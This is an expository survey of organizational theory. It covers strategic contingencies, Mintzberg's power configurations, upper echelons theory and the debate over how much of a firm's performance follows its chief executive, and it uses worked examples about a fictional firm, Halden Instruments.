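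The choice of criteria can favour one department without anyone breaking a rule. The Illinois heads ranked the number of graduate students as the fairest basis for dividing the budget. Bell suggests that powerful departments had persuaded the others to accept a standard that favoured them, because outside grants also helped them attract graduate students. The evidence for this is thin, since the heads gave graduate numbers an average rank of 2.12 and undergraduate numbers 2.44, a small difference, and people in a research university might value graduate training without any persuasion. Bell also reports Pfeffer's point that members of an organization often use respectable criteria in public to justify a decision they have already made in private.

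Defining the critical problem matters most for a firm's goals, because it affects both what the firm will try to do and who gets the money. Wyre's directors will spend on repairs if they believe the firm's problem is unreliable machines, and on sales if they believe it is slow growth. A department that persuades them to accept its diagnosis also persuades them that they need that department. Some finance executives rise in this way, by presenting a firm's difficulties as financial ones.

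Over time, colleagues may stop noticing that a department is using power. Pfeffer argued in 1981 that power becomes authority once people come to expect and value an established pattern of influence. The working paper *The Effects of Departmental and Positional Power on Job Evaluation Outcomes* also examines how power perpetuates itself, in this case through job evaluation, the procedure employers use to grade jobs for pay. It reports that a department's power affected how well its group did in the grading, and that the size of this effect depended on positional power, the power that comes with a post.

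### Do contingencies create power, or power contingencies?

If powerful departments can define which problem is critical, a correlation between handling that problem and having power could arise in either direction. Handling the problem may give a department power, or a department may use its power to have the problem it handles treated as critical. Clark points out that the early researchers had noticed this. Perrow discussed the possibility that groups manipulate uncertainty to create or keep power, and Crozier and Goldner both described groups doing so. Clark complains that they left these observations out of their theories and continued to treat power as a reward for useful work. This omission matters in cases like the tobacco factories, where breakdowns were a real problem, but the missing blueprints and lack of written instructions made the maintenance workers much harder to replace.

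Lachman's 1989 study gives the objection some support. O'Byrne and Leavy report that it confirmed that power is associated with control of critical contingencies but disputed which causes the other. Stewart Clegg made a broader criticism in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*. Critics had already charged that theories that explain organizations by their circumstances neglected how people inside use power, and Clegg argued that the idea of a strategic contingency did not answer that charge.

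Contingencies are still real despite this objection. Wyre's records department could not persuade its colleagues that a filing delay is as serious as a broken machine. Departments probably have the most influence over how a problem is defined when several diagnoses are plausible and the results take years to appear.

The samples are another reason for caution. The original test covered seven small manufacturers, and the main budget studies covered a handful of large American research universities between the 1950s and the 1970s. Universities are convenient to study because they have unusually independent departments and good records, but a company's chief executive can close a department far more easily than a university president can. Later research is sparse and gives mixed support. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, used interviews and questionnaires with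 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version of the theory. In that version, the effects of the proposed sources of power depend on whether a department controls a strategic contingency.

*Intraorganizational power in high technology organizations*, which followed Perrow's approach, is more encouraging. It reports that people in high-technology firms saw research and development as the most powerful department, where Perrow had found sales. We would expect this difference if power follows the hardest problem, since a technology firm depends heavily on new products. The result fits both the resource theory and strategic contingencies theory, so it does not help us choose between them. Importance alone also did not make a department powerful, since people saw human resources as less powerful than its importance to such firms would suggest.

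O'Byrne and Leavy tested how widely the theory applies by interviewing the chief executive and senior managers of three firms, with four or five interviews in each. Managers in all three agreed about what their firm's critical contingency was, but the theory fitted only one firm well. At that firm, a retail distributor competing with a former state monopoly, managers agreed on which departments were powerful. At a computer company, managers believed that some departments had more power than others but could not agree on which. At a direct marketing company, managers saw almost no differences in power between departments.

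The marketing company's founder took part in every decision, knew the staff's work in detail and talked constantly with those who reported to him. O'Byrne and Leavy think his close involvement most likely explains why no department stood out as more powerful, though the company had also only recently divided itself into departments. Three firms are too few to prove this, but a department gains power from controlling a critical problem only if no one above it takes the problem over, and strategic contingencies theory does little to explain when a chief executive will do so.

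## Mintzberg's internal and external coalitions

Henry Mintzberg, a professor of management at McGill University, gave outsiders a much larger part in setting an organization's goals than the theories of departmental power did. *Power in and around organizations* (Mintzberg, 1983) divides the people who try to influence an organization by how much of their time they give it. Full-time employees and volunteers form the internal coalition, and everyone else forms the external coalition. Mintzberg took the word "coalition" from Cyert and March and used it for people who compete with one another over power, so members of his coalitions are not necessarily on the winning side.

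### Outsiders and their influence

Mintzberg's external coalition includes the owners and the organization's associates, his term for its suppliers, customers, partners and competitors. It also includes employee associations such as unions, and what he called publics, which range from governments to campaign groups and newspapers. A union belongs to the external coalition even though its members work inside the organization, because it bargains with the organization as a separate body. Directors are a borderline case because most spend only a few days a year on the firm, but together they can dismiss its chief executive.

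An external coalition can be dominated, divided or passive. It is dominated when one outsider, or a group of outsiders who agree, holds the balance of power, as when a parent company owns all of a firm's shares. It is divided when a few rivals share power, such as a regulator that wants cleaner production and a union that wants to save jobs. It is passive when no outsider tries to exercise much power.

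The external coalition tends to be passive when its members are many and scattered. Suppose a shareholder who owns 0.1% of a company spends $20,000 investigating its managers. She would have to save the company $20 million to break even, and the other shareholders would receive nearly all the benefit. Each shareholder therefore has a reason to leave the work to someone else.

### Insiders and the systems of influence

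Mintzberg described four systems through which insiders influence one another. Authority is power that comes with a post, and a manager can use it by giving personal orders or setting rules and standards. Ideology is a set of shared beliefs about what the organization is for. Expertise is power based on skills that others need. Politics is influence that nobody has formally approved. Eisenhardt (1988) gives examples from executive teams, including lobbying outside meetings, withholding information and controlling the agenda.

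The form of the internal coalition depends on which kind of influence is strongest. It is personalized if a leader runs the organization by direct orders, and bureaucratic if it is controlled mainly through formal standards. It is ideologic if shared beliefs guide people, professional if experts control the work, and politicized if conflict has displaced the other kinds of influence.

In a book summarized by Barussaud, the sociologists Jean Nizet and François Pichault restate Mintzberg's theory, apply it to case studies, and object that he treats political behaviour as clandestine and illegitimate. This matters for the study of goals because a department head who lobbies for a sound project may be helping the firm. Mintzberg did accept that politics can be useful, for example when it removes leaders who have lost touch.

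### The six configurations

The three external states and five internal forms can combine in fifteen ways. Mintzberg expected six of these to be the most common and called them configurations. The examples below are his, mostly drawn from other people's research.

| Configuration | External coalition | Internal coalition | Typical goals | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Dominated | Bureaucratic | Whatever the dominant outsider wants, in measurable form | A local electricity board |
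| Closed system | Passive | Bureaucratic | Growth and other goals that serve the organization itself | The Soviet government after Stalin |
| Autocracy | Passive | Personalized | Whatever the leader wants | Ford Motor Company under Henry Ford |
| Missionary | Passive | Ideologic | Preserving and spreading the mission | Foundation for Infantile Paralysis |
| Meritocracy | Passive | Professional | Excellence in the experts' own field, and their independence | Private American universities |
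| Political arena | Divided | Politicized | No stable goals | Consolidated Edison of New York |

An owner who wants to control a firm without managing it can probably do so most effectively by appointing the chief executive, setting targets that accountants can check, and holding the chief executive responsible for meeting them. The chief executive then turns these targets into budgets and rules for everyone below, so a dominated external coalition tends to produce a bureaucratic internal one. Mintzberg cites six studies that link outside control to more centralized or more formal organizations, which makes this the best-supported part of his scheme.

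Mintzberg argued that conflict in either coalition spreads to the other. Insiders who are losing an argument look for allies outside, and rival outsiders pull departments in different directions. But when one kind of influence clearly prevails inside, outsiders tend to become passive. A strong leader resists them, and committed believers unite against them. Experts can deter them with specialist knowledge. A hospital trustee, for example, will find it hard to tell a surgeon which operations are necessary.

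The nine remaining combinations have two or more competing centres of power, and Mintzberg expected them to be less common, less stable and usually forms of the political arena. Some can last, however. A symphony orchestra combines a conductor's personal leadership with the musicians' expertise, and it can survive for decades despite the tension between them. Mintzberg called this a shaky alliance, in which two centres of power are in moderate conflict. He thought that moderate conflict could also last when it spread through the whole organization, but that intense conflict would soon either subside or destroy the organization.

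### Where goals come from

Mintzberg looked for goals in what organizations do. According to Barussaud, Mintzberg's scheme ignores whether a goal is official, and Nizet and Pichault restore the distinction between official and operative goals. They also rework Mintzberg's division between mission goals and system goals. Mission goals concern an organization's products, services or customers. System goals concern the organization or its members, regardless of what it produces. The four system goals are survival, efficiency, control of the environment and growth.

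Insiders can easily agree on system goals because these goals help with almost anything else they might want. An engineer and an accountant may disagree about which machines to build, but both lose their jobs if the firm closes. Efficiency leaves a surplus for insiders to share, and control over suppliers and customers protects them from sudden demands. Growth creates senior posts. Growth paid for by issuing new shares can also spread ownership among more people, which may weaken the owners who might have stopped managers from pursuing it.

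Mintzberg expected system goals to prevail mainly in the closed system, where administrators have power and no outsider watches closely. He cited research from the 1960s reporting that American corporations came to favour growth over profit as their shareholders became more dispersed. Growth alone is weak evidence of that preference, since owners also want a firm to expand in a profitable market. Stronger evidence would be managers repeatedly buying businesses that earned less than the shareholders could have earned by investing the money elsewhere.

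An organization can pursue several goals at once. Managers might try to increase sales while earning just enough profit to satisfy shareholders. Profit is then a constraint, and growth is the goal. Nizet and Pichault also describe conflicts in which the people doing the basic work defend the mission and their managers defend the organization. In a hospital short of money, for example, nurses might want to keep an unprofitable ward open while administrators want to close it.

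Mission goals and system goals can be hard to tell apart. Mintzberg listed the Foundation for Infantile Paralysis among his missionaries, but its move beyond polio, which Perrow discussed, may have served the system goal of survival.

### How one configuration becomes another

Each configuration can turn into any of the other five or into a new version of itself, as when one autocrat succeeds another, so there are 36 possible transitions. Mintzberg said that examples of all 36 are easy to find, but he singled out nine as the most common. He argued that each configuration contains forces that eventually undermine it and make some transitions more likely than others.

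A new organization has no rules or traditions, so power tends to go to its founder, making it an autocracy. An autocracy is fragile because it depends on one person. If the founder was charismatic, the followers may turn the founder's ideas into a shared creed and create a missionary organization. An outsider may instead take over and make the organization an instrument. A new hospital or research firm is likely to become a meritocracy early on, because its experts already know how to do the work.

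Instruments and missionaries then tend to become closed systems. Heirs lose interest in a family business, or it grows too complicated to supervise, and its administrators begin to use their power for themselves. In a missionary, beliefs harden into rules that need administrators. Closed systems and meritocracies can last a long time, partly because junior administrators or newer experts sometimes displace the old ones. Mintzberg thought that their members would eventually abuse their independence, quarrel over the proceeds and provoke outsiders, as General Motors provoked the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. The organization would then become a political arena.

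Ford Motor Company seems to fit the early part of this sequence. Henry Ford bought out the other shareholders in 1919, leaving no owners outside his family, and ran the company by personal command. Mintzberg writes that Ford almost destroyed his life's work by keeping control for so long. Mintzberg expected a large autocracy with an administrative structure to become a closed system once its leader was gone. Ford's grandson, Henry Ford II, became president in 1945. He hired executives with experience at General Motors and a group of former air force officers trained in statistical planning, and they built up the financial controls that the founder had done without. The company's shares went on sale to the public in 1956.

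By then the company had formal controls inside and thousands of small shareholders outside, as a closed system should. But the Ford family kept a class of shares that carried 40% of the votes, so the company could also count as the family's instrument. Henry Ford II also held great personal power, and in 1978 he dismissed the company's president, Lee Iacocca. The case therefore supports the claim that administrators gain power after an autocrat leaves, but only weakly supports the claim that the company became a closed system. It also shows that people can be hard to divide into insiders and outsiders, since members of the family were both.

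### The disagreement with Thompson

In Mintzberg's political arena, there may be no group powerful enough to count as a dominant coalition in Thompson's sense. Decisions are bargains among rivals, and an observer trying to infer a single goal from them might find spending in one area undoing the work of another. Thompson relied on an inner circle to settle disputes, but Mintzberg thought an organization could go on for years without settling them if it had some other means of support. His example was Consolidated Edison, an electricity company that, in Perrow's account, relied on its contacts and influence.

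The instrument is a sharper departure because a parent company can set a subsidiary's goals by owning its shares, even if it does nothing to handle the subsidiary's uncertainties. The subsidiary's chief executive and department heads may have much influence over how to reach a 15% return but none over whether 15% should be the target. A researcher who interviewed only people inside the subsidiary would mistake their power over means for power over goals.

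Thompson and Mintzberg also differ over why control of a firm shifts. Under Thompson's theory, a brickmaker in a stable market has little reason to change its coalition. Mintzberg would expect the firm's administrators to gain power over the decades as the founding family lost interest, even if the market and technology stayed the same. Comparing old and young firms in equally stable industries would be a fair test. However, Mintzberg did not say how long each stage should last, so a firm that had not yet changed would not refute him.

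### Do organizations fall into these types?

Mintzberg presented the transitions as hypotheses and said testing them would require following a wide variety of organizations over time. His evidence consists mostly of other scholars' case studies, which he chose and classified himself. He cites statistical work by Danny Miller and Peter Friesen that supports the broader idea that organizations' characteristics come in clusters, but that work does not show that these six clusters exist.

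Researchers in Brazil have come closest to measuring the configurations, by asking employees in questionnaires how well each one describes their employer. *Configuração de poder nas organizações* surveyed 1,013 employees of Embrapa, a state-owned agricultural research company, and found that missionary and meritocracy described it best. At Banco do Brasil, a large bank, *Configuração de poder* found the highest average scores for autocracy and missionary, only 0.027 apart. Oliveira, in *Poder e trabalho*, surveyed 39 teachers at each of two private colleges. Missionary and closed system scored highest at one college, and autocracy and missionary at the other.

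In all four organizations, two configurations ranked above the rest, and one was always the missionary. A bank, a research company and two colleges are unlikely to all run mainly on shared belief, so the questions about mission may partly measure loyalty or the wish to speak well of an employer. Employees of the same organization also disagreed. At Banco do Brasil, those with longer service were more likely to describe the bank as a closed system (a correlation of 0.36). They may have seen more of how its administrators use power, or they may just have become more cynical.

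None of these surveys tests whether organizations cluster, which would require measuring the two coalitions separately in a large number of organizations. Gimenez and Grave surveyed 47 organizations in the north of Paraná, also in Brazil, but to test Mintzberg's seven forms of organization, a related scheme mainly about structure. They judged their questionnaire highly valid because respondents' answers agreed with their own assessments of their organizations. This suggests that people can recognize Mintzberg's descriptions, but they could do so even if most organizations were mixtures.

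One organization can also contain two types. *Configurations de pouvoir et socialisation individuelle dans un cabinet de conseil*, based on a researcher's observations from inside a large consulting firm, describes a firm split between an entrepreneurial structure and a closed system. The entrepreneurial side relied on personal relations to adapt to an uncertain market, while the closed system kept the firm stable, and the two were in continuing tension. This fits Mintzberg's expectation that mixtures produce conflict, although no single label describes the firm.

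Another weakness of the typology is that Mintzberg can classify most exceptions as political arenas. If a researcher finds a firm with a dominant owner and powerful professionals, Mintzberg can call it a shaky alliance, and the case no longer counts against him. But his claim that such combinations have more conflict and shorter lives can be tested. A researcher would classify several hundred organizations by their owners, regulators and internal controls, without looking at how much conflict they had, and then follow them for ten or twenty years. If the nine unstable combinations turned out to be as common, peaceful and durable as the six configurations, there would be little reason to keep the typology except as a vocabulary.

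## Upper echelons theory

Upper echelons theory is about what the people at the top of an organization see and want, whereas Thompson, Hickson and Mintzberg tried to explain who gets their way. Hambrick and Mason (1984) argued in *Upper Echelons* that the backgrounds of a firm's top managers partly predict its strategic choices and performance.

When Hambrick and Mason proposed upper echelons theory, many theorists gave managers little credit. Some thought context left leaders little room to act, and others explained strategy by the economics of each industry. Bekos and Chari (2026), in *Upper Echelons Theory*, trace the theory to bounded rationality, the idea that people have limited knowledge and a limited ability to process it. Executives therefore cannot work out the best strategy from the facts alone. They rely on experience and mental shortcuts, and those with different experience may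 reach different conclusions.

### How the filter works

Hambrick and Mason argue that executives face more information than they can process, so they filter it through their knowledge, experience and values. They act on this filtered view, and their actions affect the firm's results. An observer who knows the executives' backgrounds should therefore be able to predict some of what the firm will do, but not all of it, because other things also influence what executives perceive, what they do and how the firm performs.

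The filter has three stages. Suppose sales at Halden Instruments, the fictional water meter maker, fall by 10% in a year. Its finance director trained as an accountant and its operations director as an engineer.

The first stage is a limited field of vision, in which executives notice only part of what is happening. Halden's finance and operations directors, for example, hear about different problems. The finance director spends much of her time with bankers, who tell her that water utilities are finding it harder to borrow. The operations director visits customers' laboratories, where technicians complain that Halden's meters lose accuracy after a few months.

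In the second stage, selective perception, executives take in only some of what is within their field of vision. Both directors read the same 80-page sales report. She remembers that discounts have doubled, and he remembers that one model accounts for most of the returned meters.

The third stage is interpretation. Both directors notice that Halden's three largest customers have cut their orders. She concludes that the customers are waiting for their budgets to recover, and proposes cutting costs until the market improves. He concludes that they are waiting for a better meter, and proposes developing a new sensor.

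The directors might also disagree because of their values. Even if they agreed about the customers, she might care more about steady earnings and he about Halden's reputation for accuracy. This makes a firm's goals hard to infer from its decisions. If Halden cuts its sensor budget, an observer might conclude that its executives don't care about accuracy, when they care a great deal but believe that customers are satisfied. Evidence of customers' complaints would probably lead the executives to reverse the cut if they had made it because of a mistaken belief, but not if they were indifferent to accuracy. Hambrick and Mason included both knowledge and values in the filter, so we can't tell from a correlation between background and strategy which one is responsible.

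### Backgrounds and predictions

Researchers struggle to get psychological data on top executives, and some values and perceptions are hard to measure in anyone. Executives' ages, degrees and careers are much easier to find, so Hambrick and Mason used them as proxies, or indirect measures, for how executives think. The table draws on Bekos and Chari's account of the main predictions, some of which later researchers developed.

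| Trait | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Younger executives take more risks, and their firms' results vary more | They are more open to change |
| Functional track | Marketing and research experience favours new products and growth, while production and accounting experience favours efficiency | People learn to see a firm's goals from the function they work in |
| Other career experience | Executives with long service change strategy less | They are attached to existing arrangements and have seen fewer alternatives |
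| Education | More educated executives innovate more | They process information better and tolerate ambiguity |
| Socioeconomic background | Executives from poorer families make more acquisitions and enter more unrelated businesses | They seek recognition |
| Financial position | Executives who own many shares invest more in projects with distant returns | They benefit when the firm gains value over the long run |
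| Team heterogeneity | Mixed teams decide more slowly but do better in turbulent conditions | They have more viewpoints, and more conflict |

These predictions describe tendencies, and a single decision can be hard to classify. Serfling (2014) found that firms with older chief executives had less volatile share prices and spent less on research, as the prediction about age implies. Those firms also made more acquisitions outside their existing business, which supports the prediction if such acquisitions are a cautious way to spread risk but contradicts it if they are bold moves into unfamiliar markets. Serfling reads them as cautious, which is plausible given the lower volatility.

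Hambrick and Mason conceded that in their method "some important but complex psychological issues are bypassed" in favour of broad tendencies (quoted in *How influential is experience*). They argued that if background traits turned out to matter, later researchers could look for the psychology behind them. But data on these traits were so easy to collect that many researchers kept using them instead.

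### Job demands and the 2007 restatement

In *Upper Echelons Theory: An Update*, Hambrick (2007) kept the central premise that executives' experiences, values and personalities affect how they interpret situations and therefore what they choose. By then he and his colleagues had also identified two conditions that should make the effect stronger or weaker. One is managerial discretion, the range of choices open to an executive, because an executive's background can hardly influence a firm's strategy when there is no choice to make.

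The other condition is executive job demands, meaning how difficult executives find their jobs. Hambrick, Finkelstein and Mooney introduced the concept in *Executive Job Demands* (2005). The difficulty can come from the complexity of the work, owners' expectations or the executives' own ambitions. Executives under heavy demands have less time to analyse a problem and rely more on what has worked for them before, so their backgrounds should predict their choices better. Executives with more time can investigate the problem, so their choices should fit the circumstances more closely.

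If Halden's finance director has three months to study the fall in sales, she may visit the customers' laboratories and learn about the inaccurate meters. But if a loan falls due in two weeks, she will probably cut costs, because that is how she got her previous employer through a recession.

Owners who put more pressure on executives may therefore get less of what they want. Business Journal's *Intense Job Demands Hinder Executive Performance* reported Hambrick and colleagues' argument that strict board oversight, threats of prompt dismissal and pay that depends heavily on results may hinder executives' performance. An owner who turns a firm into an instrument, in Mintzberg's terms, might make its strategy depend more on its chief executive's habits.

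But pressure could also make backgrounds matter less. An overloaded executive may copy a rival, and the rival's experience would then predict the firm's strategy better than the executive's own. Ganster (2005) drew on stress research in his commentary on *Executive Job Demands* and called for a finer-grained account of job demands. This could be useful because an absorbing technical problem might improve an executive's thinking, while the threat of dismissal might narrow it. Hambrick and colleagues built on several of his points in their reply, *Executives sometimes lose it, just like the rest of us* (2005).

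Researchers have been slow to test these ideas. Zhu, Jia and Li (2022), in *Executive Job Demands and Firm Innovation*, note that Hambrick considered job demands one of the theory's most important concepts, yet they found no earlier research on how job demands affect innovation or on when the theory of job demands holds.

Researchers have made more progress studying personality and teamwork. Bekos and Chari describe a 2007 study in which Arijit Chatterjee and Hambrick found that firms with narcissistic chief executives changed strategy more and made more acquisitions. These firms also had bigger wins and losses, but their overall performance did not differ significantly from other firms'. In a 2003 study by Randall Peterson and colleagues, how the top team made decisions accounted for the entire relationship between chief executives' personalities and firms' performance. This suggests that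 chief executives can affect a firm by changing how colleagues work together, as well as by choosing its strategy.

### Combining perception and power

The theories of power explain whose preferences win, and upper echelons theory explains where those preferences come from. Strategic contingencies theory implies that a stricter accuracy rule would give Halden's engineers more power, but it doesn't predict whether they would build the most accurate meter possible or a cheap one that just meets the rule. We might be able to predict that from their careers. Upper echelons theory can also predict that the engineers and accountants will disagree, but we can't tell from their backgrounds alone who will prevail.

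Hambrick and Mason partly avoided this problem by studying whole teams. They expected a team's traits to predict strategy better than the chief executive's alone, because chief executives share decisions with their colleagues. Cannella and Holcomb (2005), in *A Multi-Level Analysis of the Upper-Echelons Model*, object that the model is really about individuals. Researchers mostly apply it to teams, but it does not fully explain how team members with different views reach a decision together.

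One way to fill this gap is to give more weight to the preferences of powerful executives. Suppose Halden has $10 million to invest, and each of its four top executives wants to spend a different amount on sensors. The weights in the table show each executive's share of power within the team.

| Executive | Preferred spending on sensors | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, an engineer | $8 million | 0.5 |
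| Head of sales | $2 million | 0.3 |
| Finance director | $2 million | 0.1 |
| Operations director | $4 million | 0.1 |

Treating the four as equals gives predicted spending of $4 million, the simple average. Multiplying each preference by its weight and adding the results gives $5.2 million. Bekos and Chari report that Sydney Finkelstein found support for this approach in 1992, when the relationship between executives' traits and strategy became stronger once he accounted for how power was distributed among them.

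A weighted average is still a crude model of bargaining. The head of sales might accept $8 million for sensors in exchange for two new sales offices, or the chief executive might ignore everyone else. Power also affects what executives perceive, as when a department controls the reports they read.

An executive's post may also affect what they want. Jensen and Zajac, in *Corporate Elites and Corporate Strategy* (2004), contrast upper echelons theory, which emphasizes preferences that come from a person's background, with agency theory, which emphasizes those that come from their position. An accountant who runs a firm may want to expand it because a larger firm brings her higher pay and status, while a board member with the same training may want to stop her. Researchers who recorded only their training would expect them to agree. Comparing people who have similar backgrounds but different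 posts, and the reverse, would help to separate the two influences.

### The black-box objection

Hambrick and Mason explain strategy by what executives notice and how they interpret it, but researchers who compare executives' ages and careers with firms' results observe neither. Critics call this the black-box problem, which Barbara Lawrence raised in 1997 and Richard Priem, Douglas Lyon and Gregory Dess developed in 1999.

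Demographic traits are only a rough measure of how executives think. Two engineers of the same age may have spent their careers on different problems and learned different lessons. A researcher who treats them as alike may find no relationship between training and strategy, even if their experience strongly affected their choices.

A more serious difficulty is that several processes can produce the same correlation. Suppose firms led by older executives spend less on research. The executives might have become more cautious, or they might expect to retire before the research pays off. The firms might also be older and have fewer promising projects. If approaching retirement is the reason, a bonus linked to the firm's value ten years later might change the executives' choices. The bonus would have much less effect if the reason were a lack of promising projects.

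Ramos's (2015) master's thesis, *Testing the Upper Echelons Theory in the European context*, studied European companies using data from 2004 to 2013. Its largest sample covered 634 companies and 2,417 top managers. Companies with older managers had more debt, the opposite of what Ramos expected from the theory. He suggested that European firms depend heavily on loans and that lenders favour experienced managers. If so, managers' age may affect how much a firm can borrow without affecting how much its managers want to borrow.

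This explanation depends on what lenders think of the managers rather than on the filter. *Toward a Stakeholder View of Upper Echelons* reviews research on such "second-order effects", in which outsiders judge a firm by its executives' traits and respond accordingly. An observer trying to infer a firm's goals could mistake the lenders' preferences for the managers' own.

Defenders of demographic data point out that other researchers can check an executive's age or degree, and that studies using the same observable traits are easier to compare. The proxies can also be useful for prediction even if nobody knows why they work. An investor who wants to know whether a firm will cut its research budget may not care how its chief executive thinks. But someone asking whose goals a firm serves needs to know why its executives acted as they did.

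In an encyclopedia entry on the theory, Hambrick (2016) wrote that dozens of studies had confirmed its basic logic. The studies most useful against the black-box objection measure an intermediate step, as Theresa Cho and Hambrick did in 2006 with American airlines after deregulation. According to Bekos and Chari, Cho and Hambrick found that managers' attention accounted for part of the relationship between top teams' traits and changes in strategy. This supports Hambrick and Mason's claim that background affects what executives notice, but something other than attention must explain the rest of the relationship.

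Another approach is to compare how people interpret the same event. *Opening the Black Box of Upper Echelons* studied how students processed information about the financial crisis and compared the results with observable traits of top management teams. Because everyone was responding to the same crisis, differences in interpretation are easier to attribute to the people themselves. However, students have no experience running a bank, so they may not interpret a crisis as executives would.

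An executive's thinking may also change while in office. Lorenz Graf-Vlachy, Jonathan Bundy and Hambrick studied how the complexity of chief executives' thinking changes with time in the job in *Effects of an Advancing Tenure on CEO Cognitive Complexity* (2020). A record of an executive's education and earlier career cannot capture such changes, because it is fixed by the time they are appointed.

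Neely and colleagues (2020), in *Metacritiques of Upper Echelons Theory*, compared the main criticisms of the theory with ten years of research and identified unresolved problems. Bekos and Chari cite their review for the point that demographic proxies capture broad tendencies but neglect the psychological processes behind executives' choices. Hambrick and Mason had conceded much the same in 1984, but as a temporary limitation of starting a new line of research.

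A stronger test would be to record what each executive noticed, believed and wanted before a decision, then compare those records with what the firm did. At Halden, a researcher could ask the finance and operations directors separately why sales had fallen, and what they would do if the other's explanation were correct. If the finance director would pay for a new sensor once she accepted that the meters were inaccurate, her disagreement with the operations director was about the facts. If she would still refuse, she probably wanted something different for the firm. The directors who appointed her may have wanted the same thing and chosen her for that reason.

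## How much of a firm's performance follows its chief executive

Upper echelons theory would explain little if firms did about as well under one chief executive as under another. Some sociologists think this is close to the truth. Since 1972, researchers have tried to settle the question by estimating the CEO effect, the share of the variance in a firm outcome, usually profitability, that is associated with who is chief executive. Estimates range from almost nothing to nearly 40%. Researchers disagree mainly about how much of an executive's record is luck and what to compare that record with.

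### The case that leaders matter little

A new chief executive takes over factories, debts, contracts and a workforce that other people assembled. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that such commitments make organizations slow to change. A steelmaker with $2 billion of blast furnaces cannot become a software firm just because its new chief executive wants it to. The firm will probably lose money under anyone if demand for steel collapses, and even a mediocre executive will look good when demand soars.

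Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, reject the sceptics' conclusion but accept that executives face many other limits. Executives feel pressure to adopt policies that other firms regard as normal. Some work for a founding family, or under a predecessor who has stayed on as chair of the board. Others limit themselves because they are attached to the status quo or lack imagination. Boards may also choose among candidates with similar careers, in which case even an executive who is free to act might make much the same decisions as the other candidates would have made.

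Sceptics about leaders' influence could also cite studies from the 1970s. In a 1972 article, Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor examined 167 companies from 1946 to 1965. According to Hambrick and Quigley, the article attributed 14.5% of the variance in return on sales to leadership, and a 1978 replication by Weiner with 193 firms found 8.7%. Salancik and Pfeffer, who had found that powerful departments did well in university budgets, concluded in a 1977 study that mayors had only a limited influence on city budgets.

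The share of performance that follows the chief executive measures only the differences between the people who hold the job, so a small share does not mean that a firm could do without one. If all of an airline's pilots are equally skilled, none of the variation in its safety record will follow the pilot, even though the planes need pilots. The share could also be small if executives have plenty of power but use it in the same way.

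### How researchers divide up the variance

Most studies measure performance by return on assets, a year's profit as a percentage of the value of what the firm owns. Variance decomposition splits the variance of these returns, their average squared distance from the mean, into shares associated with the year, the industry, the firm and the chief executive.

Suppose Halden Instruments and one rival each have two chief executives, one after the other, who serve two years each. Both firms are in the same industry and the economy is steady, so only the firm and the executive affect performance.

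| Firm | Chief executive | Yearly returns | Executive's average | Firm's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden | A | 6%, 8% | 7% | 9% |
| Halden | B | 10%, 12% | 11% | 9% |
| Rival | C | 1%, 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Rival | D | 3%, 5% | 4% | 3% |

The average of all eight returns is 6%. Squaring each return's distance from 6 and adding the results gives a total variation of 100. Each firm's average is 3 points from 6, so the firms account for 8 × 3², or 72. The average return under each Halden executive is 2 points from the firm's average, and under each of the rival's executives it is 1 point from that firm's average, so the executives account for (4 × 2²) + (4 × 1²), or 20. Each return is 1 point from its executive's average, which leaves 8 × 1², or 8, unexplained. The firm effect is therefore 72% and the CEO effect 20%.

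Real studies do the same with thousands of firm-years, each of which is one firm's result in one year. Researchers usually add the year first, then the industry, the firm and the chief executive, and record how much each addition improves the fit. *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) treats as typical a 2007 study of 108 American firms by Craig Crossland and Hambrick. In that study, the year accounted for 3.6% of the variance in return on assets, the industry for 11.8%, the firm for 19.1% and the chief executive for 13.4%. The separate effects of these four factors left the other 52.1% unexplained.

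The results depend heavily on the order in which we add the factors. Anyone who knows that B is in charge also knows that the firm is Halden, so if we add the executives first in the example, they account for 92% and the firms for nothing. When Quigley and Graffin added CEOs first in their own data, the CEO effect rose from 18.0% to 52.8%. That increase of 34.8 points nearly equals the 35.1% that industry (9.3%) and firm (25.8%) had accounted for before.

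Either order can bias the estimate. Adding executives last credits the firm with strengths that an executive may have spent years building, while adding them first credits executives with advantages they inherited, such as a monopoly. Hambrick and Quigley defend the usual order, with executives last, arguing that context influences executives more than they influence it. Earlier American studies of profitability, most of which used this order, found CEO effects of 8.7% to 31.6%, generally between 10% and 20%. The share also varies by country and industry. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) found that it had grown over the decades, and Kleindienst, Haj Youssef and colleagues studied how it fluctuated during the global financial crisis.

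### The dispute over chance

Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that much of the CEO effect is luck. Good and bad luck tend to balance out over a long period, but he told Carrier Management (2015) that the average chief executive serves only four years. A lucky event early in a short tenure may have no unlucky one to offset it, and the executive then gets the credit.

To measure this problem, Fitza kept the real firms, industries and tenures in his data but replaced every return with a random number. No executive could have influenced these numbers, so the CEO effect should have been zero. It averaged 13.3% over 100 trials, compared with 17.7% in the real data. Fitza subtracted 13.8%, the top of the range for the random data, from 17.7% and concluded that only 3.9% was clearly distinguishable from chance.

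Random data produce a CEO effect because each category that researchers add to the model, such as a particular chief executive, gives them another average to fit, and each average accounts for a tiny share of the variance by chance. With 20,348 firm-years, that share is about 1 in 20,348. Quigley and Graffin's sample has 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 firms. The firm averages are already in the model, so the executives add 3,627 − 1,399, or 2,228, new averages. The expected CEO effect in random data is therefore 2,228 divided by 20,348, or 10.9%. The same calculation predicts every share that Quigley and Graffin found in random data.

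| Factor | Number in sample | New averages | Share predicted by counting | Share found in random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 20 | 19 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Industry | 213 | 212 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Firm | 1,399 | 1,186 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Chief executive | 3,627 | 2,228 | 10.9% | 11.0% |

Fitza's figure is higher than 11.0% mainly because he included executives who served for only one year. Such an executive's average is that year's return, so it fits perfectly. When Quigley and Graffin put these executives back, the CEO effect in random data rose to about 13.0%. They also suspected that the number of chief executives reported in Fitza's article, 2,634, was a misprint. The arithmetic supports this, because a sample of his size would need about 4,050 chief executives to produce 13.3%.

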